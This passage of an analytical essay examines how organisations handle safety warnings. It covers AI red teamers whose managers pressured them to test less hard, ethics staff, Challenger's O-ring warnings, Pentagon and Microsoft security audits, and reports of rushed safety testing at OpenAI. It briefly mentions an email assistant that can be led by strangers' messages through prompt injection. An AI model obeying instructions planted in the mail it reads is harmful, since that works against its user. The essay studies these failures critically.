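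P3, who tested AI for an e-commerce company, said regulators were unlikely to single her company out because violations were common, and that the safest company would sacrifice customer experience. Her company would therefore avoid being the least compliant, she said, "but we'll aim to be the second least". If regulators pursue only the worst offender, each company can avoid enforcement by being slightly safer than one rival, and none gains by raising the general standard. Ren and colleagues add that companies trying to catch up with the leaders use their scarce computing power to make models more capable, which leaves less for testing.

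Keyword lists reflect Chinese content rules, and a company elsewhere would face different regulators. But the incentive to do the minimum could arise anywhere enforcement is patchy.

Many of the testers were badly placed to resist pressure. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and an intern who depends on a manager for a reference will find it hard to ignore a hint to test the product less rigorously. P3 said that after men complained or left, managers gradually moved the work of checking AI-generated pornography to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Most companies offered no formal psychological support.

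### Weaknesses of the red-team interviews

The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had done red teaming for less than a year. Someone on a first or second project has little to compare it with and may mistake an ordinary change of scope for interference. The five university researchers could describe attacks and tools but were less likely to have worked under a launch deadline themselves.

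Nobody interviewed P7's boss, the leaders who stopped the weather test or P11's product director, so the study's explanations of their behaviour are guesses based on the testers' accounts. Ren and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to past spending, but none of the testers they quote mentions it. P7's boss was worried about future trouble, which would fit a manager protecting a launch date or a contractor hoping to keep a customer just as well.

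P7 and P8 both worked for firms that clients pay to test their systems. Ren and colleagues first say that "leadership" ordered the weather test stopped, and later that the client was furious. A client that stops a test is resisting a finding about its own product, whereas a testing firm whose boss asks for gentler attacks may just want another contract. A company with its own red team wouldn't have that second problem.

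The two cases may be the same. Both men described leaders who wanted the blue team to win, and both mentioned false weather information. P8's team and the red team on P7's government project each had six members. Participants recruited one another, so two colleagues could easily have entered the sample.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, because a design is easier to change before a company has invested heavily in it. This is plausible, but they inferred it without comparing early tests with late ones. Nearly everyone in their study tested late, so it can't show that early testers meet less resistance. Resistance could also cause late testing, since managers who don't want bad news may schedule the test for the final week. Those managers might ignore an early finding too.

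The advice also conflicts with the point about closeness, because a red team that works beside the developers for a year will know their defences far better than one that arrives for two weeks. Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public and using catalogues of risks to find blind spots. A company could use an internal team from the design stage and add a new outside team before release, though it would have to pay for both.

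### Ethics staff at technology companies

Sanna Ali and colleagues found less open hostility in their interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They spoke to 25 people, mainly current or former members of responsible AI programmes, whose job is to make products fairer and less harmful. Product teams were usually agreeable. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said nobody was antagonistic to her suggestions, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

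Teams often asked for an ethics review after training the model, which led to a scramble before the launch. Some interviewees had better experiences when they joined while a product was still an idea, because their suggestions could then shape it. These accounts are the closest the interviews come to comparing early and late testing, but the teams that asked for advice early may also have been the most willing to take it. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, asked why a team would come to ethics review "so late in the game" and thought early contact would remove most of the anger.

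Product teams also wanted numbers. James, an intern at a company that profited from users' attention, had to find evidence that leaving harmful activity unchecked would cost the company more than restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. A red team with a working attack still has to estimate how often criminals would carry out the same attack successfully, and a product team can demand more precision than anyone could supply.

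Reorganisations caused other problems. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Each reshuffle also broke some of the personal contacts that ethics workers relied on. A new manager may be more open to bad news, but may never have heard of the flaw or of the predecessor's promise to fix it.

People who objected could put themselves at risk. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to spot a problem close to launch and have no protection if he reported it. Sam said that calling loudly for more brakes was risky because the company's process had no place for it. People can respond by raising only the concerns they expect to win, which leaves little disagreement in the official record.

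Ali and colleagues included one opposing view, from Siva, a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product, that launches went through review, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. The last claim is hard to accept because academics had publicly criticised racial bias in the algorithms of his part of the company. His point about the team's size is stronger, since a central team that can't test everything must decide what to leave untested.

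Other product managers may not know that their company has a responsible AI team. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team there. The sample is tiny and consists of personal contacts, but it suggests that some products receive no criticism because nobody has thought to ask for it.

The study has a selection problem of its own. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, and those with the most sensitive cases may have been the least free to. The study also interviewed ethics staff rather than red teamers. Several interviewees said their own position was informal, whereas companies already had established checks for privacy and security, so a security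 tester may have more authority than they did.

### Engineers who raise concerns

Software engineers outside ethics teams and red teams can face the same pressures. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who had worked on software and interviewed 21 of them. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Many were contractors or employees of firms outside the technology industry, and their concerns ranged from programming errors to military uses of their work.

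The outcome of raising a concern depended partly on how much of the organisation's plans it called into question. One engineer experienced both extremes. He reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes after several serious accidents had made everyone nervous. The company carried out a large investigation and traced the error to a data entry mistake.

On another project, a client wanted software that rounded down the map coordinates of houses, which would have denied some owners certain kinds of insurance. The engineer suggested a third answer, "check further", for houses near a boundary. The client cut him off and said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned.

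The same person raised a technical problem each time, so his skill at persuasion is unlikely to explain the difference. The crane error stopped the software from doing what its buyers wanted, whereas the client had asked for the rounding. Recent accidents also made the danger from the cranes easy to imagine. Red-team findings can be of either kind. Everyone wants a repair if the email assistant crashes when it opens a long message, but if it obeys strangers because it can read and send mail, the flaw comes from features the company promised.

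Some people succeeded by making practical or business arguments instead of ethical ones. A machine-learning researcher worried that software for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it and persuaded them to build a tool that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Kate, one of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This tactic works when the safer option is also cheaper or better for sales, but otherwise leaves the objector without an argument.

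Engineers' ability to refuse depended on money and immigration status. Those with savings or no dependants found it easier to give up work. One interviewee said that colleagues on H-1B visas, which tie foreign workers in the United States to an employer, may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. An engineer on hospital software refused to release a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

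A friendly workplace didn't always make it easier to object. Some people found it harder because the boss was pleasant or the owners had tried to bond with them, and one interviewee found it easier when he worked remotely and cared less about his manager's opinion. Others said that trust and easy access to executives helped. A company that wants people to report flaws should therefore look at what happens to those who do, since people in a cheerful office can still be very reluctant to spoil the mood.

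Widder and colleagues acknowledge that people chose to take part because they had a concern to describe, so the results can't show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives some idea, citing a 2024 survey in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But some of those developers may never have objected to the project, so the figure doesn't show how often objections are rejected.

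### A year after a penetration test

Researchers who interview people about disputes will naturally hear about disputes. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, instead started with a single test and followed all of its findings. The researchers, from the German security institute Fraunhofer SIT, spent a year studying a team at a large software company. Its 37 members worked in Asia, Europe and North America on a web dashboard for business figures. They were experienced developers, but most knew little about security.

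The company hired consultants, who spent two months attacking the product and reading its code. They found 56 flaws, rated 24 of them critical and 14 high, and entered them all in the developers' issue tracker. A month later they ran a three-day workshop for 23 team members. The developers had fixed only 4% of the flaws before the workshop, but they fixed about 77% in the two months after it. The rest took more than four months, and the team eventually dealt with almost all of the flaws.

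That result is far better than one would expect from the red teamers' stories, and the study describes no order to stop and no campaign to lower the ratings. Managers wanted to get the "number down" so that they could argue their case inside the company. Developers worried more about flaws that involved many components, because fixing one part might break another. The researchers couldn't tell whether the workshop or the release cycle had prompted the burst of repairs. If it was the release cycle, the approaching release date helped to get flaws fixed.

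Developers also know how to repair the kinds of flaws found, such as broken encryption and missing access checks. With flaws in AI models, the number of open tickets might fall more slowly, or might fall because people had accepted weak fixes. The researchers don't report an independent retest, even for these familiar software flaws.

Very little changed after the repairs. The researchers interviewed 14 team members between six and ten months after the workshop. Many said they were more aware of security, and some called the workshop an eye-opener, but they couldn't name a specific change in how they worked. One of the team's seven groups had added a few general questions to its checklist, such as whether a feature might have introduced new vulnerabilities. Nobody could name a person responsible for the product's security, and one developer answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?"

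A penetration test finds only a sample of a product's flaws. Similar flaws remain in code the testers didn't reach, and a team that keeps writing code the same way will add more.

The team built software using Scrum, a method in which small groups organise their own work while managers set priorities according to business value. Developers and managers each left security work to the other. Developers felt that nobody would give them time or credit for it. "If we did not do it, nobody would notice," one said. Managers regarded security as part of the general quality that the self-organising groups ought to provide, and thought that training was enough.

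Türpe and Poller (2017) explain why Scrum and security fit badly together. Scrum is good at meeting explicit requirements, but customers often take security for granted and never ask for it. Security also takes substantial work that fixing bugs can't replace. The dashboard team tracked repairs with tickets and a count that managers watched, but didn't track work to prevent new flaws in either way.

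In *Can security become a routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) describe how the group used a "stabilization routine" to deal with the flaws but did not change how it developed new features. Members agreed that the group needed to change, yet they defended the structure that prevented it. That structure gave the groups control over their own work and got the product out, which managers and developers both wanted. Persuading these developers that security mattered would have achieved little, since they already believed it.

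*First-time security audits as a turning point?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account of the study, identifies the lack of anyone dedicated to security as an obstacle. Appointing such people may bring other difficulties. *Relationship Status*, a study of developers and security experts who work together in Scrum, found persistent trouble between the two groups and no workable way to balance business needs against security. The relationship lacked openness, respect and courage, which are among Scrum's official values.

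### What observation over time adds

Researchers would have reached different conclusions about the dashboard team at different times. At the start, most of the 15 members who answered a questionnaire hoped that the test would begin a continuing effort to improve security. Just before the workshop, ten of 12 respondents were excited about it, though eight hadn't looked at the test results. During the workshop, the developers were focused and enjoyed the work. Two months later, the issue tracker showed a successful clean-up. Only the interviews after six months or more showed that routines had stayed the same. Türpe and colleagues had planned to study the test's lasting effects, but changed their question when they found so few.

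Following a complete list of findings also corrects for selective memory. About 11 of the 56 flaws were still open two months after the workshop. Developers asked for a memorable story would probably describe one of those rather than a routine fix to an encryption error. P7 and P8 may likewise have worked on many findings that caused no trouble. Their interviews show that bosses sometimes interfere with tests, but not how often.

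The researchers also checked what people told them against tickets, minutes and the team's internal wiki, which contained no new security material beyond the coordination of repairs. The documents supported developers who said that they had become more aware but struggled to name a change. In the red-team study, no other evidence supports a tester's memory of a boss's hint.

But Türpe and colleagues can't show what caused the team's behaviour, because they followed only that team over the year and had no similar team that received only the test, or neither the test nor the workshop. Fewer than half of the members answered each questionnaire. The three papers on the test describe the same team, so they aren't independent evidence. The researchers observed the developers directly only during the workshop and otherwise relied on documents and interviews. In *An Analysis of the Role of Situated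 Learning*, Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021) got closer to daily work by having a doctoral student join a software company as an engineer for eight months.

None of these studies followed an AI red team in this way. A researcher could join one before testing begins, write down which attacks the testers plan, and record each decision to drop one and the reason for it. Managers could explain their reasoning at the time, before they knew whether the product would succeed. Such a study might capture what P7 described, because an attack that testers abandon after a hint from the boss never enters an issue tracker as a finding.

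## What official investigations found at NASA, the Pentagon and Microsoft

P7's boss never had to explain to a researcher why he wanted gentler attacks, but official investigators can question managers and check their answers against what people wrote at the time. They did this at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, at the US Department of Defense in 2018 and at Microsoft in 2024.

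### The night before Challenger's launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, shipped the boosters in segments, and each joint between segments relied on two rubber O-rings to hold the gas in. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised Thiokol's work.

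The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had found jet-black grease between the O-rings afterwards, a sign that gas had got past the first ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes testimony from both sides of the prelaunch teleconference. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the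 night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. A senior manager then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund dropped his objection, and Thiokol faxed its approval. Nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

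Lund said that the burden of proof had moved. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready, but that night he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Everyone agreed that the data were inconclusive, which is a reason to wait if a release requires evidence that the product is safe, but a reason to proceed if only evidence that it is unsafe can stop the release. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the fatal flight. An engineer who had "proved" that every joint would fail at that temperature would have been wrong about most of them. A red team would face much the same problem if it had to prove that a criminal will succeed with an attack.

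The engineers could also have made a stronger argument. Marshall doubted that cold mattered, because gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. But managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found that rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If damage had occurred at random on seven of the 24 flights, the chance that these would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis, and Boisjoly had said he couldn't quantify his concern when Marshall asked him to.

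The people with the final say on the launch were never told of the engineers' objections. Late that night Mulloy and his manager spoke by phone to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but not that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring issue settled and a matter to be handled at his own level. After many hours of testimony in which no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff, the Rogers Commission discovered that no one had thought to invite them to the teleconference.

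### Nine years of warnings

Marshall's engineers had objected to the joint long before Boisjoly did. In 1977 a test with pressurised water showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, recommended a redesign. In 1979 he drafted a memo, signed by his superior John Miller, that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply.

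Ray raised his findings more than three years before the first shuttle flight, which counts against the idea that early findings get a better hearing. His managers gave more weight to Thiokol's ground firings of whole motors, which had not leaked, than to the water tests. In NASA's history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore* (chapter *The Challenger Accident*), Hardy says that NASA had tested too little and too late. To save money, Marshall had moved from testing parts to testing whole systems, which tied it to one joint design and cost more in the end.

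On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings, which nobody had expected it to touch. Thiokol later calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Further tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Then in April 1985 a ring in a different type of joint lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the latest predicted maximum. Engineers blamed a weak leak check and raised the test pressure, and flights continued.

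Marshall formally barred further launches that July, but Mulloy waived the bar for six flights in a row, the last of them Challenger's. In December, Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol asked for the O-ring problem to be closed while serving on a task force that was still looking for the repair. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called that entry an error by the people who ran the system.

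NASA was trying to fly more often than it could manage. The Rogers Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the programme, and NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. Some workers worked 72-hour weeks. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, thought Congress and the administration had helped create the schedule pressure.

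Thiokol's contract made matters worse by offering up to 14% of its value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for a good safety record. To get extra money for a redesign, the company would have had to file a change request, which meant admitting that its joint had failed. Its task force had five full-time engineers out of 2,500. One member began an October 1985 memo with the word "HELP!" Divided incentives and reluctance to admit a mistake are both evident here, and the records aren't enough to separate their effects.

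The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The company's contract was coming up for renewal, and NASA had begun asking other firms about becoming a second supplier. Jerald Mason, the manager who had told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, denied that Marshall's remarks made much difference to him.

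### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster because she wanted an example of an organisation breaking its own rules. As she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), the commission's report gave the impression of "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives, she found that people had consistently followed NASA's procedures and that commissioners had misunderstood these people's technical language. She published her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996.

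She called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. A part behaves in a way its designers didn't intend. Engineers study the fault, make a repair and set a limit on the damage they consider safe. The next flight returns with damage inside the limit, so the fault now counts as expected behaviour. Worse damage then leads to another study and a higher limit. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, another NASA history, describes the process as a gradual redefinition of the anomalous as normal. No step requires anyone to break a rule or believe they are taking a serious risk.

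Mulloy later said that because NASA had accepted O-ring erosion and expected it, it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. After each of several flights with damaged rings in late 1985, he reported to headquarters that the damage was within past experience or that there had been no anomalies.

Feynman called the same pattern "a kind of Russian roulette", in which every safe return persuaded NASA to lower its standards a little. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that Vaughan rejects the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows the odds. The waivers were a procedure that needed approval from project management, engineering and quality staff, although they look like the plainest violations.

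Her account is convincing about most of the nine years, but less so about who was told what. NASA's rules required Marshall to report problems with its most critical parts to the programme office in Houston, but news of the launch bar and its waivers apparently never reached it. *The Challenger Accident*, mostly sympathetic to Marshall, also reports that the centre evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence from the conclusions of an August 1985 briefing saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Marshall's managers may honestly have thought the sentence was wrong, since they didn't believe that temperature mattered, but the people at the briefing lost the chance to judge for themselves.

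The disagreement affects the remedy. If managers knowingly gambled, NASA could replace or punish them. If they sincerely believed the joint was safe, their replacements would inherit the same limits and reassuring flight history, and would probably reach the same decision.

The Rogers Commission recommended a new joint design, independent oversight of that design, a flight rate that NASA had the resources to sustain, and a safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency. NASA set up the office and hired its chief from an aerospace company. But in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on re-entry after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had come to treat it as normal. The board that investigated the accident, which Vaughan worked with, reached conclusions similar to those about Challenger.

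An AI company could drift in the same way. Every model it releases has known weaknesses, and most releases cause no disaster. A team might accept an attack that works 5% of the time because the last model had the same weakness, then accept 8% because the difference is small. The company could set its limit before testing and require a new argument from anyone who wanted to raise it, but this might not prevent the drift, since Thiokol produced a new argument each time.

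### Weapon systems at the Pentagon

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined security warnings that had not yet been followed by a disaster. Its auditors read reports of security tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. The testers had found flaws in nearly every weapon they tested that could cause a mission to fail.

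The testers' methods were often simple. A two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Some officials questioned whether such results were realistic. One programme complained that testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have, and another complained that testers had asked for design details. Testers and National Security Agency officials replied that the extra access made up for limits on time and money that an enemy wouldn't face. One team had only 41 hours with a system because outside factors cut the test short, whereas an enemy could spend months or years on it. In another case, testers couldn't test a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon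 depended on it.

The officials' objection is weaker for weapons than for most products, because the likely attackers include foreign intelligence services. For an AI product, the strength of the objection depends on which attackers the company expects. A tester who works without the product's filters may learn a good deal about what a patient expert could do, though little about what a casual attacker could.

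Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, but testers routinely got past such controls. One system carefully separated user roles, but its internal traffic was unencrypted, so testers could read an administrator's password.

In one test, only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been fixed, and the testers used the rest to take control again. Programme officials said they had found a solution but for some reason nobody had implemented it, and they blamed contractor error. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had already reported. The German dashboard team, by contrast, eventually dealt with almost all of its 56. GAO chose its cases as illustrations, and the nine programmes don't represent the whole department, so one in 20 isn't an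 estimate of the share of flaws the Pentagon fixes.

GAO found less evidence of schedule pressure than of missing requirements. Until about 2014, many programmes had no high-level security requirement for their weapons. Their offices tried to avoid security tests, arguing that they shouldn't be graded on something nobody had asked for. Repairs were also slow for good reasons. One programme was supposed to install software updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months, and a faulty one could be catastrophic on an aircraft or missile.

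The auditors also found something like normalisation among the weapons' operators. When testers crashed one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack, because it often crashed for no apparent reason. On another, the intruder alarm was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

The Pentagon had begun to respond before GAO's audit, issuing or revising at least 15 policies and guides from 2014. Congress had also ordered it to assess every weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to judge the effect. Its 2021 report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity: Guidance Would Help DOD Programs Better Communicate Requirements to Contractors*, found that programmes had better access to experts and were testing more. But three of the five contracts it examined had contained no security requirements when the department signed them. A contractor can reasonably refuse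 to fix a flaw for free if the contract never mentioned security, so additional testing may find more flaws without leading to more repairs.

### Microsoft's security culture

In May and June 2023, hackers with links to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that let users into their accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

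The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The company replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had contributed to a large outage. It had no alarm for old keys that were still in use. Pausing the replacements to keep the service running was reasonable, but Microsoft never resumed them. The company still couldn't say how the hackers had got the key, and a customer, the State Department, noticed them before Microsoft did.

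The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and judged that the company could have prevented the intrusion. It had asked other cloud companies how they handled keys, so it could compare Microsoft with its rivals. The Rogers Commission could not make such a comparison for NASA. The board also recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider delaying new features until security had improved. But it could not compel testimony, and its report describes no engineer like Boisjoly, whose objection managers heard and overruled.

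ProPublica's *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says* (2024) reports that Andrew Harris, who worked on security at Microsoft, discovered a flaw in 2016. An intruder who controlled a certain server on a customer's premises could forge credentials for the customer's cloud accounts and leave little trace. Microsoft's security response team said this didn't cross a "security boundary" because the intruder would already have to be inside the customer's network.

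Harris proposed that customers temporarily switch off a feature that let staff log in once for everything. He told ProPublica that product managers refused because a public warning might alert hackers and because it could cost Microsoft federal business. He left in August 2020. That December, it became public that Russian hackers had got into US agencies through software from another company, SolarWinds, and had used the weakness Harris described to reach cloud accounts.

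Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority and that its assessment of the issue had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. ProPublica's reporters had neither a commission's access to documents nor interviews with the company's top officials, so the evidence for a commercial motive is mainly the recollections of Harris and former colleagues. The technical disagreement doesn't depend on those recollections. Microsoft's rule made sense for a flaw on its own, but attackers combine flaws, and GAO warns that several minor weaknesses can together allow a serious attack. A company that grades findings one at a time will tend to underrate those that become dangerous only after another break-in. A similar argument about an AI assistant, that the attacker would first have to get text into the user's mailbox, is much weaker because anybody can send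 an email.

### Paying executives for security

Microsoft started its company-wide Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, a month after the board's report appeared. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "do security" when they had to choose between security and another priority, even if that meant delaying new features. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on security from that July. Other employees would have to discuss security in their performance reviews.

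The pay reform is meant to address divided incentives like those of the invented product manager, but the sums are small compared with the rest of an executive's pay. For the year to June 2024, Nadella asked the board to cut his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it fell to about $5 million, roughly half what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63% to about $79 million, mostly in shares. Microsoft's share price probably gives its leaders a stronger incentive than the bonus does, and investors may reward a new product sooner than they punish a flaw in it. A bonus for senior leaders also may not influence the manager several levels down who decides whether to delay a product.

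Most of the evidence that the programme had an effect comes from Microsoft itself. In April 2025 the company reported that the programme had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, and that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete. It had also moved the system that signs passes into better-protected machines, a change directly relevant to the 2023 intrusion. These are real changes in effort and equipment, but they don't show whether product managers now accept findings they would once have rejected. The money, the memo and the pay reform also arrived together, so nobody can say which of them had an effect.

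Microsoft's products continued to have serious flaws. In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, the company's document-sharing software, using variants of flaws that Microsoft had tried to repair earlier that month. The first repair was incomplete, which a thorough retest should catch. One bad repair doesn't show that the reform failed, and the board could not check whether it had, because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed its members that January.

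### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators of a disaster know its outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias. This bias makes a warning that came true look clearer than it was, and the manager who rejected it look more foolish. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew the actual outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

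Hindsight can also distort testimony after a disaster. William Lucas, director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, was certain that he would have objected to the Challenger launch had he known that Thiokol's engineers opposed it almost unanimously. Yet at five that morning he had learned that some people at Thiokol had initially recommended against launching below 53°F. He had also seen the company's signed approval, and he did not pursue the matter. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Lucas's case suggests that some of them might still have gone ahead after hearing the facts and seeing the signed approval.

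*The Challenger Accident* accuses the inquiries of relying on hindsight and ignoring favourable evidence about the joint. The criticism has some merit, because seven successful ground firings did look reassuring in 1980. But Ray's objections from the 1970s don't depend on hindsight, and neither does Boisjoly's memo of July 1985, which warned of a catastrophe and the loss of human life.

Such memos still have a selection problem, because investigators looked for them after the joint had failed. Engineers may have written equally worried memos about parts that never caused trouble, and no commission would have had a reason to collect those. Suppose that managers overruled 90 late objections over some years, and one of those decisions led to a disaster. An inquiry could establish in detail how managers made that decision, but it couldn't work out how often they were wrong to overrule an objection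 without examining the other 89, including any in which the engineers were right about the danger and the company was lucky.

GAO's study is less prone to hindsight bias because its auditors didn't know which weapons an enemy would attack. That also meant they couldn't tell whether the programmes had ignored the flaws that mattered most. An AI company could get a better estimate from its own records by giving outside reviewers old findings and the evidence managers had at the time, without revealing which findings later led to incidents.

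## Reported cases at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Most of the published cases concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Researchers studying an AI company usually hear one side at a time, from anonymous staff, former employees or the press office, though leaked messages and court testimony occasionally provide firmer evidence. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, could question both the engineers who objected to a launch and the managers who overruled them.

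### GPT-4o's launch party

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a new procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Three people told The Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said in the Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

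A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests took a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough. In April this person had warned company leaders that time would be tight, and they had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

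The two sides agree on most of the facts. The party is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies plan events in advance and the staff expected the model to pass. Outside red teamers had worked on GPT-4o for months, so the single week covered only the company's tests for catastrophic risk.

Under the fallback plan, a bad test result would have meant losing the improvements made since the earlier version, but OpenAI could have kept its launch date. That makes a finding much easier to accept, and the invented product manager with the email assistant had no such option. But the plan would have worked only if the earlier version didn't have the same flaw and the testers could find it within a week. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also knew that it would have little time to analyse the results.

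Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Both men gave their names, which makes them better witnesses than the Post's three sources, though Saunders had left before the GPT-4o tests.

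### Days to test o3

OpenAI told the Post that it would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate the new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Its sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A person who had tested o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. The same person called the new pace "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

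OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, then head of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a fair objection to comparing six months with a few days, because a computer may repeat overnight tests that once took people weeks. But automation helps mainly when testers know what they are looking for. One of the newspaper's sources said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A team with a few days can check the next model for those capabilities, but is much less likely to discover a new one.

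OpenAI had committed to testing what its models could do after fine-tuning (further training on specialised material), because someone planning misuse might train them that way. The Financial Times found that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Readers can check this complaint against the published safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. The report gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

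The other complaint was that testers worked on checkpoints rather than finished models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If they are, a product manager can't reasonably dismiss a finding just because it came from a checkpoint.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the only critic named in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

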